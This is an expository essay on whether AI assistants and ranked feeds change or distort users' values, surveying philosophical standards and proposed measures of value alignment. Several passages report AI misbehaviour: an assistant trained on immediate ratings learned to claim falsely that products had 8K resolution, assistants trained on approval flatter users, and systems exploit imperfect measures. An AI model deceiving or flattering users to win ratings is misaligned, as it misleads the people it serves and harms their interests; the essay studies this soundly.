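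Stray and colleagues call their 1.5-degree change similar to Piccardi and colleagues' result, but the two figures measure different things. Stray and colleagues measured the gap between people's feelings about the two parties, which shrank partly because people grew cooler towards their own side. Combined with a question about befriending opponents, the change was 0.027 standard deviations, far below what researchers conventionally call small. They also say the 1.5 degrees reverses about two and a half years of rising polarisation, which makes the change sound larger than it is because American polarisation has risen by only about 0.6 degrees a year.

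Six months of altered ranking thus moved people no further than one week had in the earlier trial. If each week had added as much as the first, the six-month effect would have been clearly larger. The comparison is rough, because the interventions differed and the extension didn't work on phones, where most social media use takes place. Still, it suggests that a feed shifts attitudes slightly and keeps them there, and it gives little support to the idea that the shift grows every week.

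Several other trials found no measurable change in polarisation. Stray and colleagues describe trials in which academics worked with Meta during the 2020 US election to give people a chronological feed, remove reshared posts or show them fewer sources they agreed with. These null results do not contradict the small positive ones. Gauthier and colleagues estimated that switching the algorithm on changed a combined index of party loyalty and party feeling by −0.004 standard deviations, and their statistics imply a margin of error of roughly 0.035 either way. This rules out a substantial effect, but not one as small as Stray and colleagues found. Gauthier and colleagues also cite a 2018 experiment in which people who left Facebook for a time became less polarised, so the null results may mean that rearranging a feed affects polarisation less than giving it up.

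The ranking of policy issues in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment is the only outcome here that resembles a value. People who switched to the algorithmic feed became about five percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime. This could reflect a change in beliefs rather than values. Someone who sees more posts about crime may conclude that it is more common than she thought and rank it higher, without caring any more about safety than before. None of the three trials reports a general measure of values that could distinguish between these explanations.

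Stray and colleagues also asked people about their recent experiences on the platforms. Those who saw the new rankings reported slightly worse experiences, by 0.038 standard deviations. The decline was largest where the ranking inserted news or posts that defied party stereotypes, perhaps because these displaced posts that people valued. Time spent fell a little on Facebook and Reddit but rose on X by about 20 seconds a day. The survey had no separate question about X, so the people who spent more time there may not be the ones who reported worse experiences.

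## Deciding whether a changed value is a distorted one

Even a trial that measured values perfectly could show only that an assistant or feed had changed them. To call the change a distortion, researchers also need a standard for judging it. *The Intercepted Self* (2025) asks whether an AI assistant should preserve people's existing preferences or encourage legitimate changes, and what, if anything, makes a change legitimate.

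The user who quarrelled with her friend is a test case. In January she wanted her friends to tell her hard truths. She then talked most evenings to an assistant whose training had favoured comforting replies, and by July she cared much less about hearing them. She was less anxious, saw less of her blunter friends, and thought she had been too hard on herself. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), a study of young adults in relationships with AI companions, describes a similar mix of effects. Its participants said constant validation made them more confident and less anxious, but the study suggests it may also make the friction and compromise of human relationships feel less worthwhile.

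### The values she started with

One option is to compare her July values with her January ones, which the assistant cannot have influenced. Under this test, a company cannot improve its result by changing the user. People sometimes want others to judge them by their earlier values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* retells Derek Parfit's story of a young Russian socialist who will one day inherit a fortune and fears that wealth will make him lose his ideals. He asks his wife to think of him as no longer existing if that happens, whatever his richer self may say.

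*HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a test of how well assistants support users' control over their own lives, also starts from the user's stated values. Its scoring guide deducts five points for directly pressing a user to abandon a stated value and three for subtler steering, such as unsolicited counterarguments. The deductions apply whether or not the value is good.

It is hard to tell whether a changed value is a distorted one because people's values can improve. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, imagines Giang, who values seriousness in everything but would like to value it slightly less. If he spends time with his friend Gail, his preferences will drift towards hers. Measured against his starting values, this change is a distortion, even though he wants it.

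Counting people's wishes about their own values would solve Giang's case, but some growth is harder to wish for in advance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses the philosopher Agnes Callard's account of people who aspire to a value they barely grasp. Someone learning to appreciate wine has a reason to keep tasting it, but cannot yet say what there is to appreciate. An assistant that holds people to their present values could block such growth. In the simulations in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), stronger anchoring to past preferences lowered the population's utility. But the simulations depend on an assumption about what counts as utility, so this result cannot settle which values should count.

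### The values she would have had anyway

People's values change for many reasons, so comparing a user's current values with her earlier ones would attribute every change to the assistant. Researchers can instead compare her current values with what they would have been if she had not used the assistant. A randomised trial can estimate this difference for a group, though not for one person.

But life without the assistant may also have shaped people badly. In *Sour Grapes* (2016 edition), the social theorist Jon Elster discusses the fable of a fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. Elster calls this an adaptive preference, one that has adjusted to what the person can get. The fox thinks the grapes are sour only because he expects to go without them, but someone who judges a situation only by whether it satisfies people's wants would see no loss in keeping them from him.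 Elster adds that any arrangement would satisfy people's wants if those wants adapted without limit, and that the fox would still have been better off with the grapes.

Whole societies can produce such preferences. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes argues that social norms make it easy for women to see themselves as dutiful, submissive wives. If an assistant led one of these women to want more for herself, her new ambition would count as a distortion if we judged it against what she would have wanted without the assistant.

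### What she would endorse on reflection

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed a test for nudges, which are changes in how a choice is presented, such as putting the healthier food at the top of a menu. In Pettigrew's account of the test, in *Nudging for changing selves* (2023), a nudge is legitimate if the person would approve of it afterwards, given unlimited time, all the relevant evidence and no errors in reasoning. We can apply this test to the user by asking whether she would approve of her new values if she knew how the assistant's training had favoured comfort and what her friendships would be like as a result. This allows for growth, lets her reject a preference that came from poor options, and leaves the decision to her.

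But someone must first decide what counts as an error. Pettigrew considers a person who pays £140 a month into a pension and could pay £200, but prefers to keep the money because they care little about their retired self. If caring so little is irrational, they would care more under the ideal conditions and would approve of a nudge to save more. If it is reasonable, they might not approve. Economists and philosophers disagree about whether it is irrational.

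The user faces the same kind of trade-off, because a hard truth that hurts now may save a friendship later. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (2025) presents this as a general dilemma for AI relationships, in which the AI can cater to people's immediate preferences or challenge them for their long-term benefit.

Reflection also has limits that more time cannot remove. L. A. Paul, in *Becoming a Vampire* (2014), imagines a person whose friends have all become vampires and love it. They say that she cannot know what it is like until she becomes one too. Their testimony is of limited help because they now have vampires' preferences. The Center for Humane Technology's 2021 podcast episode *Do You Want To Become A Vampire?* applies Paul's question to social media, asking whether people should go by their preferences now or by those they will have after becoming users.

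### What her later self endorses

There is good reason to accept the user's own verdict in July, because by then she has lived with both candour and comfort, which she had not done in January. Sharma and colleagues rely on a similar idea when they treat a user's regret as a sign that a judgement or action went against the user's values.

But her approval may result from the change. If months of comforting replies have taught her that a good friend soothes, she will judge the change by that standard and approve. Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, point out that after some life-changing decisions people might be happy whichever option they had chosen, so their approval cannot show which option was better.

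Regret can mislead too. In another of Pettigrew's examples, Cheragh is deciding whether to write a novel. Writing it would improve her judgement and raise her literary standards so far that she would find the book poor and wish she had never written it.

A person's approval both before and after a change is not enough to make it legitimate, as an example from Pettigrew shows. Someone values becoming a parent at 128 and remaining childless at 120. If they became a parent, they would value parenthood at only 12 and childlessness at 8. They prefer parenthood at both times, yet it leaves them with a life they value far less. Pettigrew therefore averages how much the person values each life at different times during that life. If the present self gets three quarters of the weight, parenthood scores (¾ × 128) + (¼ × 12) = 99. The childless life scores 120, because the person's values would not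 change. A nudge is legitimate if this kind of average favours it both before and after.

The verdict can depend on how much weight each of the user's selves gets. Suppose that in January she values a candid life at 10 and a comforting one at 6. With the assistant, she would value the comforting life at 16 by July. Without it, she would still value the candid life at 10. Pettigrew permits giving her January self three quarters of the weight, which puts the comforting life at 8.5, below the candid life's 10. He also permits equal weights, which put the comforting life ahead at 11.

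A later self who is enthusiastic enough can also outweigh almost any earlier objection. Pettigrew first says that it seems wrong for a government to nudge a contentedly childless person into adopting. But he then sets the future parent's value for parenthood at 128, and the nudge scores higher under his method, 38 to 12. A company could pass the same test by making its users enthusiastic enough. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul objects that the method treats a person's future selves as other people and assumes that different selves' values can be measured on the same scale.

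### How the change came about

How someone came to hold a value may matter more than the value itself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a common distinction between rational persuasion, which uses honest arguments so that people authentically endorse their new beliefs, and manipulation, which influences people to achieve a goal without their full awareness or understanding. It also notes that harmful manipulation is hard to separate from legitimate influence.

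The same change can be troubling in one person and admirable in another because of how it came about. The preface to *Sour Grapes* compares the fox with a Stoic or Buddhist who deliberately trains herself to want only what the world offers. Both stop wanting the grapes, but she planned the change, while the fox's desires changed through a drive working "behind his back."

The user's change looks more like the fox's. The assistant never argued that candour was overrated, so she had no claim to dispute. Hundreds of comforting replies made hard truths seem unnecessary. This may not count as manipulation in the *International AI Safety Report*'s sense, since the developers may have wanted good ratings without intending to change her values. But her values changed without her noticing, which suggests that a standard based on intention would miss much of what training on approval can do.

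But good changes can also happen without argument. People who fall in love change their plans and preferences in many small steps, few of which they examine. Giang will pick up Gail's lightness in much the same way. Openness does not guarantee a good result either, since the friends whose step counts took over their holiday knew exactly what their Fitbits measured. Researchers also disagree about what openness requires. Honest counterarguments are a normal part of rational persuasion, yet *HumanAgencyBench* penalises unsolicited ones. If the user says in July that she values comfort over candour, an assistant that argued for candour unprompted would lose points.

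### Where the verdicts differ

The table applies each standard to the user, assuming that without the assistant she would have kept her January values.

| Standard | Is the change a distortion? | What could alter the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Her values in January | Yes | Evidence that she already wished she cared less about criticism |
| Her values without the assistant | Yes | Evidence that a new job or partner would have softened her anyway |
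| Informed reflection | Unclear | A decision on whether it is an error to prefer comfort now to better friendships later |
| Her own view in July | No | Later regret, perhaps after a mistake that nobody warned her about |
| How the change came about | Probably | Evidence that she knew how the assistant worked and chose it to become gentler with herself |

Her earlier history could make the two clearest verdicts look wrong. Suppose her father never praised her, and she grew up believing that praise was worthless and only criticism was sincere. Her January value would then be a case of sour grapes, and the assistant might have helped her recover from it. Yet the change would still count as a distortion if we compared her new value with the one she held in January, or with the one she would have held without the assistant.

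The same explanation could fit her July values. The assistant rarely criticises her and she sees less of the friends who do, so she now hears few hard truths. She may have stopped wanting them because they are hard to get, as the fox stopped wanting the grapes he couldn't reach.

Comparing her values with those she held in January is biased against change, while relying on her view in July is biased in favour of it. When the two conflict, evidence about how the change happened is especially useful because it doesn't require choosing between them. Researchers could also tell her how the assistant's training worked, have her use a more candid assistant for some weeks, and ask her again. The case for calling the change a distortion would be strong if she then wanted the candour back and weaker if she still preferred comfort, though the second assistant would have influenced her too.

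### The questionnaire is also a score

Most of these standards require a record of what she valued at different times. Suppose she rates the statement "It is important to her to hear the truth, even when it hurts" 5 out of 6 in January and 3 in July. She may care less about the truth, or she may now read "even when it hurts" as describing cruelty. Her rating could also stay at 5 while she starts to count the assistant's agreement as the truth, and Schwartz's portraits would not detect that kind of change.

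Designing the questionnaire also involves choices that evidence cannot settle, such as whether a gentle half-truth counts as honest. Many philosophers think a measure is politically legitimate if such choices match the values of the people it affects. The philosopher Miguel Ohnesorge calls this the alignment approach and opposes it in *We Should Not Align Quantitative Measures with Stakeholder Values*. Its supporters disagree about how to achieve the match. Anna Alexandrova supports polling citizens, as the UK's statistics office did when it asked them what mattered to their well-being. She and Mark Fabian also worked with a charity whose beneficiaries helped define well-being and choose the questions. Andrew Schroeder would use the values of the whole democratic public, because measures tailored to particular groups could weaken trust in science.

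Ohnesorge argues that all these proposals share an unproven premise, that scientists can reach a successful quantitative measure by many routes, each suited to different people's values. He counts a measure as successful only if equal differences on the scale represent equal differences in the thing measured, and results are stable and agree across instruments. For a questionnaire, researchers would have to show, for example, that moving from 2 to 3 represents the same change as moving from 5 to 6. The alignment projects concern well-being and mental health, where nobody has shown this, so they cannot support the premise.

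Ohnesorge's evidence against it comes from the study of earthquakes. Early scales ranked an earthquake's intensity at each place by effects that people cared about and could report, such as "general panic". Citizens helped collect the data, and the resulting maps showed where future damage was likely. But the levels were not evenly spaced, and different signs of intensity could indicate different levels. Charles Richter's magnitude scale of 1935 gave each earthquake a single number based on instrument readings. Keiiti Aki's later scale based the number on the physical event at the source, multiplying the area of the fault that slipped by the distance it moved and the rigidity of the rock.

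This made measurements consistent around the world but changed what "earthquake size" meant. The new number was little help in predicting which streets would be damaged, and seismologists in this century have revived intensity scales for that purpose. Ohnesorge concludes that people who want a measure to be both quantitative and faithful to the values of those affected will often have to give up one or the other. He still thinks measures need political legitimacy and suggests looking for it elsewhere.

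One case cannot show how often this happens, and earthquakes have a physical source to measure, which values may lack. But the history suggests how a more precise measure of candour could go wrong. Researchers could get consistent results by counting the criticisms the user accepts each month, yet lose track of whether anyone tells her what she needs to hear. The history also suggests that a measure can be useful even if its steps are not equal. A ranking is enough to show that she once put candour above comfort and now does the opposite.

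### Values still in formation

Schmer-Galunder (2026), in *Culture in the Code*, draws on anthropology to argue that putting values on a common scale distorts them, however well researchers choose the questions. One reason is the incommensurability that Tan and colleagues describe. A treasured friend is not interchangeable with someone else who performs the same social function. The meaning of an act also depends on the relationship. A hard truth from a friend who has stood by the user for ten years means something different from the same words from an assistant. If the user now dislikes hearing hard truths from software but still wants them from her friend, a single question about "the truth" would miss the difference.

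Values also take time to develop. Schmer-Galunder uses the anthropologist Marcel Mauss's account of gifts, in which people wait before giving something in return, because doing so at once would turn the gift into a transaction. Someone may likewise resent a friend's criticism for months before she values it. Schmer-Galunder describes values as "open and in formation" and argues that optimising for a fixed version of them prevents that development. Nguyen's tailoring argument leads to a similar worry about metrics.

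This argument counts more against optimising for a questionnaire score than against using the questionnaire. Asking someone about her values once a year need not stop them from developing, although the questions may influence how she thinks about them. But if values are never finished, neither the January answers nor the July answers can be treated as the user's true values. Researchers could instead look at whether she can still revise her values. Sharma and colleagues similarly treat values as something each person must discover for herself, and warn that an assistant that substitutes its own judgement for hers can disempower her, even if the aim is to help.

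The evidence in the user's case would be whether she still has friends who will contradict her and whether she ever listens to them. If she has such friends and sometimes listens, she could come to value candour again. The standard that a value should stay open to revision has exceptions, though, because people who marry or become parents deliberately make some values harder to revise, and they may be right to do so.

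## Scores that try to keep more of what users value

Researchers have proposed several ways to record more of what people care about than clicks or quick choices between two replies do. Some proposals track disagreement between raters or what happened after people received advice, and others involve asking people about their values directly. A system still has to send one reply or put posts in one order, so each proposal loses some of this information at that step.

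### A spread of scores

An ordinary reward model averages away disagreement between raters. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried to keep it with a method they call distributional preference learning. The data are the usual pairs of replies and picks, with no record of who picked. But the model gives each reply a bell curve of possible scores, with an average μ and a standard deviation σ, instead of a single number. The probability that reply A beats reply B is

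P(A beats B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ(t) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below t. Training looks for the averages and spreads that make the recorded picks most probable. A second version replaces the bell curve with a separate probability for each of several evenly spaced scores, so it can represent two opposed camps with nobody in between.

The spreads stand for disagreement, so they need not shrink as the data grow. Siththaranjan and colleagues summarise them with

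r² = variance of the averages / (variance of the averages + mean of the squared spreads)

A low r² suggests that something other than the text affected people's judgements. The bell-curve version gave an r² of 0.89 for comparisons about helpfulness, 0.77 for comparisons about harmlessness and 0.53 for the two mixed together, although the model was not given the instruction the raters had followed. A single r² is hard to interpret without such a comparison, because the second version gave 0.53 for harmlessness alone, the same figure the bell-curve version gave for the mixture.

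To choose a reply, the program must turn each curve back into one number. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried a cautious rule that scores a reply by the point on its curve with only 1% of the curve below it. With this rule, on requests written to trick an assistant, the second version preferred the harmful answer in 13% of cases, down from 32%, and it was no less accurate on ordinary requests. Without the rule, both versions did worse than the ordinary reward model's 25%, so the gain came from how the program used the spread.

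Caution can lower the average benefit. In the earlier worked example, a program that had everyone's benefits but ranked replies only by the lowest would correctly choose the frank reply, whose lowest benefit is 0.5, over the flattering one, whose lowest is 0.1. But it would also choose a bland reply worth 0.55 to everybody over the frank reply, whose average benefit is 0.66.

Comparisons alone may not reveal how widely each reply's scores are spread. Reply A wins 84% of the time if its average score is one point ahead and the combined spread is one point, but also if it is three points ahead and the combined spread is three points. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) therefore adds coarse labels of each reply's quality. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) uses a method that can learn score curves with several peaks, and finds such curves more often where human raters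 disagree more.

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) trains several reward functions, so that the share of them that prefers one reply to another matches the share of people who do. Each function can then be used to train a separate assistant, and no one has to sort the raters into groups first. Someone must still decide which assistant answers which user. If a company wants only one assistant, it could try to maximize the average benefit across all types of user, but *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that this may require knowing each rater's type, which the data often omit.

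### Ratings given after the consequences

A spread of scores still records what raters thought when they first read a reply. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) changed when the rating happens. They studied assistants that advise people on shopping, restaurants and courses. In the shopping version, the assistant can see the features and prices of three products, while the shopper has to ask about them. She might need a television with 8K resolution. The true benefit is −1 if she buys a product that lacks what she needs and 0 if she buys nothing. Otherwise it is the price of the cheapest product that meets her need, divided by the price she paid.

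A language model played the shoppers and compared pairs of conversations. When it judged the conversations as soon as they ended, training raised satisfaction but pushed the true benefit below zero. One assistant learned to claim that products had 8K resolution when none did. When Liang and colleagues instead simulated the purchase and revealed whether the product met the shopper's need before asking for the judgement, satisfaction and true benefit rose together.

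A rater who judges advice immediately has to predict how it will turn out, and the assistant can make that prediction too optimistic. The simulated outcome comes from a model that does not rely on what the assistant said, so the simulation may contain mistakes, but the assistant cannot create mistakes in its own favour by misleading the shopper.

Liang and colleagues also had 200 people shop with one of the two finished assistants.

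| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on buyers returning the product | 64% | 23% |

A company that collected only the ratings in the first row would have thought the two assistants equally good.

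The results of advice about a quarrel are harder to simulate than those of advice about buying a television, where a table records whether each model has 8K resolution. Predicting how a friend will react to an apology requires information about the friend, and nearly all the information the system has about her comes from the conversation. If the simulation uses that conversation, the assistant can influence the forecast again. Waiting for the real outcome would avoid this, but it takes weeks, and the user's standards may have changed by then.

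### Feeds ranked by values

Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, let users choose which values they want to see in their feeds. A language model, GPT-4o, scores each post from 0 to 6 on how strongly it supports each of Schwartz's nineteen values. The user sets a weight for each value, from −1 for less of it to 1 for more. The program then adds up the weighted scores, much as X's formula does:

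score = w(caring) × caring + w(humility) × humility + … over all nineteen values

Suppose the user who quarrelled with her friend is tired of stories about people walking away, so she sets caring to 1, humility to 0.5 and independent actions to −0.5. A second user wants to read about people making their own way, so he sets independent actions to 1, achievement to 0.75 and caring to 0.25. Both leave every other value at zero. The table gives invented labels for three posts and the resulting scores.

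| Post | Caring | Humility | Independent actions | Achievement | Her score | His score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I cut her off" | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | −2.5 | 5.0 |
| "I apologised" | 5 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 7.0 | 1.25 |
| "My friends threw me a party for my promotion" | 3 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 3.0 | 4.5 |

Her score for the apology is 1 × 5 + 0.5 × 4 = 7, so it ranks first, ahead of the party post and then the post about cutting off a friend. His feed has the opposite order. If he raises caring to 0.5 in the hope of seeing more posts like the apology, the party post moves to the top with 5.25, while the apology stays last with 2.5. People who set such weights have to guess at effects like this.

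The labels also lose a good deal of information. A post by a woman who has left a violent husband might also score 5 for independent actions, and the first user's weights would rank it lower along with the others. A score of 0 can mean that a post ignores a value or attacks it, so a post mocking kindness and a post about the weather both get 0 for caring. Because the program adds up the values, a user cannot ask for independence only where it comes with care for others.

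Jahanbakhsh and colleagues ran two experiments with posts from people's own X feeds. Participants saw two unlabelled feeds, one ranked by X and one ranked by a program according to values, and had to say which was which. In the first experiment, the program used one value that the participant had rated highly on Schwartz's questionnaire. The 141 participants were right in 76.1% of trials, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They were right much more often when the value was caring (89.7%) than when it was avoiding upsetting others (47.1%).

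In the second experiment, 250 people set the weights themselves. They recognised their feed in 72.6% of trials when they had changed one weight and in 61.5% when they had changed more. People would score about 61.5% if they truly recognised the feed a quarter of the time and guessed otherwise. Yet for the 47 people who could adjust all nineteen weights, the new order had almost no relationship to X's (average Kendall's τ of 0.06).

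People can recognise a feed without wanting to read it. Each experiment lasted one session, so neither shows whether people would keep using such a feed. The weights people chose also correlated only moderately with their own values (0.39 on average), perhaps because someone can value achievement in her own life without wanting to read about other people's promotions.

### Asking users whether the system understood them

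The Perceived Value Alignment Scale, which Hegemann and colleagues published in October 2026, asks people about the system instead of the content. Users rate their agreement with thirteen statements from 1 to 5. Eight concern value understanding, or whether the system seems to grasp what matters to them, such as whether it "can put itself in my shoes". The other five concern value manifestation, or whether its actions reflected what matters to them. All five describe failures, such as "led me away from what I wanted", so the researchers subtract each of these answers from 6. The overall score is

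(average of the eight understanding answers + average of the five reversed answers) / 2

Suppose the user fills this in just after a flattering reply. She gives every understanding statement a 5 and every failure a 2, which becomes 4, so the overall score is 4.5. A month later, her friend is no longer speaking to her. She still feels understood, so she gives every understanding statement a 5 again, but she now gives every failure a 4, which becomes 2. The overall score drops to 3.5, which is still above the midpoint of the scale.

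Hegemann and colleagues tested whether scores on the scale differed between good and bad behaviour. Participants saw a self-driving car or a travel assistant. The car turned across traffic either carefully or riskily, and the assistant planned a trip to either London in England or, by mistake, London in Ontario. Across 658 people, the better behaviour raised scores for value manifestation by 0.81 standard deviations for the car and 0.96 for the travel assistant. It raised scores for value understanding by only 0.24 and 0.45. These mistakes were easy to see, whereas bad advice about a friend may look good for weeks. Participants also watched or read about the systems without using them.

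The paper suggests using the scale to train AI systems. An AI grader could read a conversation and answer the statements on the user's behalf, or a reward model could learn to predict real users' answers to a six-item version. Nobody has tested either method. Hegemann and colleagues warn that a system trained this way might learn to seem to understand users without doing so. The car results add to this worry, since a real difference in conduct barely changed how well people thought the car understood them. If a warmer tone changes that impression more easily than conduct does, training could favour tone. In the overall score, a one-point gain in understanding cancels a one-point loss in manifestation.

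### Interviews and the moral graph

None of these scores records why someone holds a value. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) used a chatbot to interview people about how an assistant should answer a difficult question. If someone replies with a slogan, the chatbot asks what they pay attention to when they make such a choice themselves, or about a time when they lived by that belief. It then writes a "values card", a short list of things to pay attention to, leaving out anything that is only a means to an end. For someone choosing a restaurant where they can reconnect with an old friend, the card would include whether the place allows an intimate conversation but not whether it is open, which is only a practical matter.

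To combine the cards, participants read short stories by GPT-4 in which someone moves from one value to another in a particular context. They then say whether that person became wiser. If most say yes, the researchers draw an arrow from the first value to the second, and the arrows together form a moral graph. In the context of advising someone who is hurt, an arrow might run from making her feel supported to helping her work out what she would say to her friend when calm. PageRank, the algorithm Google first used to rank web pages, then scores each value. A value scores higher when more arrows point to it and when those arrows come from high-scoring values.

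The researchers tried this with 500 Americans and three questions, one of them from a Christian girl considering an abortion. The process usually took about 15 minutes, and the trial produced 85 values and 100 arrows. Among participants, 89.1% felt well represented and 89% thought their value had ended up in a fair place. *OpenAI x DFT*, the Meaning Alignment Institute's report on the trial it ran, adds that 71% said the process had clarified their thinking. On the abortion question, the value most common among women who had faced that decision rose to the top as more people took part, although nobody had marked these women as experts. In a simple vote count, it slipped slightly.

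GPT-4 wrote each story to make the change in values look like a plausible gain in wisdom, and Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that this could have swayed participants. Showing other participants a story about the opposite change would show how much of the agreement came from the writing.

The graph keeps reasons and contexts that a reward model loses, but training on it would probably reduce them to a single number again. Klingefjord and colleagues suggest finding the highest-ranked value for the context and having people or an AI system rate how well each reply follows that value's card. The card would then serve as a kind of rubric. They left the training itself for later work.

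In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025) describe the moral graph as one of a group of methods they call thick models of value. These models restrict what can count as a value, so that a craving or a political slogan is not treated the same as friendship. A designer might accept only values that are part of living well, that come from real choices or practices, that hold up across many people and situations, or that improve on an earlier value. The last test could help with the user whose wish for candour faded, because the designer would check whether her preference for comfort corrects something she had missed.

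Edelman and colleagues say that such rules constrain the form of values and leave their content open, but form and content are hard to separate. They exclude acquiring wealth, for example, because it is only a means to other ends, while Schwartz counts wealth among his nineteen values. A system built on Schwartz's list would therefore measure a concern that a system built on these rules would ignore.

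### When a better measure becomes the target

A common objection to all these proposals is that Goodhart's law applies to better measures too, since a system trained on one will exploit whatever errors remain. But some errors do more harm than others, and hindsight ratings remove one that an assistant can easily exploit. In the shopping tests, true benefit kept rising throughout training. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) addresses another error, scoring a reply higher merely because it agrees with the user. Its measure would reward assistants for changing their answer only when the user offers new evidence or a new argument. Training on that measure could in turn produce an assistant that refuses to change its answers just to appear independent.

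The moral graph offers some protection of a different kind, because each value applies only in its own context. An assistant comforting someone in distress would follow another value once the conversation turned to what to do next. Klingefjord and colleagues concede that a system could still push a value too far within one context.

Developers can also keep some measures out of training. Hegemann and colleagues recommend pairing their scale with measures of behaviour that do not depend on the user's impression, and checking again whether the scale works once systems have trained on it. A developer could train on ratings, then ask a separate group of users a month later how the advice had turned out. If the developer uses those answers to choose between versions, they become a target too, but choosing among ten finished versions puts far less pressure on a measure than training does. The developer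 also needs to act on the answers, as OpenAI failed to do when its expert testers had doubts about the flattering GPT-4o update.

Rotating measures gives only partial protection. If training picks one of three measures at random each time, a trick that gains 3 points on one measure and loses 1 point on each of the others still gains a third of a point on average, so training will favour it. Rotation discourages tricks that lose more on the other measures than they gain on one, but it does nothing about an error that all the measures share, such as a flattered user's mistaken belief that she got good advice.

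When users set the weights, a company no longer picks one formula for everyone, and people who write posts cannot aim at a single set of weights. They could still aim at the labels, for instance by adding a line about kindness to an angry post. Users' own choices can also cause trouble. The feed that Milli and colleagues simulated from stated preferences, for example, kept attacks on political opponents. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest limiting how far anyone's weights can move a value from its usual level among users, so that nobody can completely silence opposing values. The company or the public would still have to decide on that limit.

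### What is in use

The table gives the most advanced step researchers have reported for each proposal. They have not reported using any of the proposals in a large commercial assistant or feed.

| Proposal | Most advanced reported step |
|---|---|
| Spread of scores | Tests on collections of human judgements |
| Hindsight ratings | Training of small open models, with a trial of the shopping version by 200 people |
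| Feeds ranked by values | Two single-session experiments with posts from people's own X feeds |
| Perceived Value Alignment Scale | Tests of the questionnaire, with no training on it |
| Moral graph and thick models of value | A trial with 500 people, and a small released model |

The small model is the Meaning Alignment Institute's *WiseLLama-8B*, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 that the institute trained on artificial conversations using an explicit representation of values. It has a public demonstration, but Edelman and colleagues describe thick models of value as "still mostly theoretical".

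Some simpler systems related to these proposals are already in use. The social network Bluesky lets people choose between ranking algorithms, and the tools Skyfeed and Graze let them build their own, though not necessarily around values. Liang and colleagues write that, as far as they know, companies still train shopping assistants on how satisfied customers are at the end of the conversation, before anyone knows whether the product was right.
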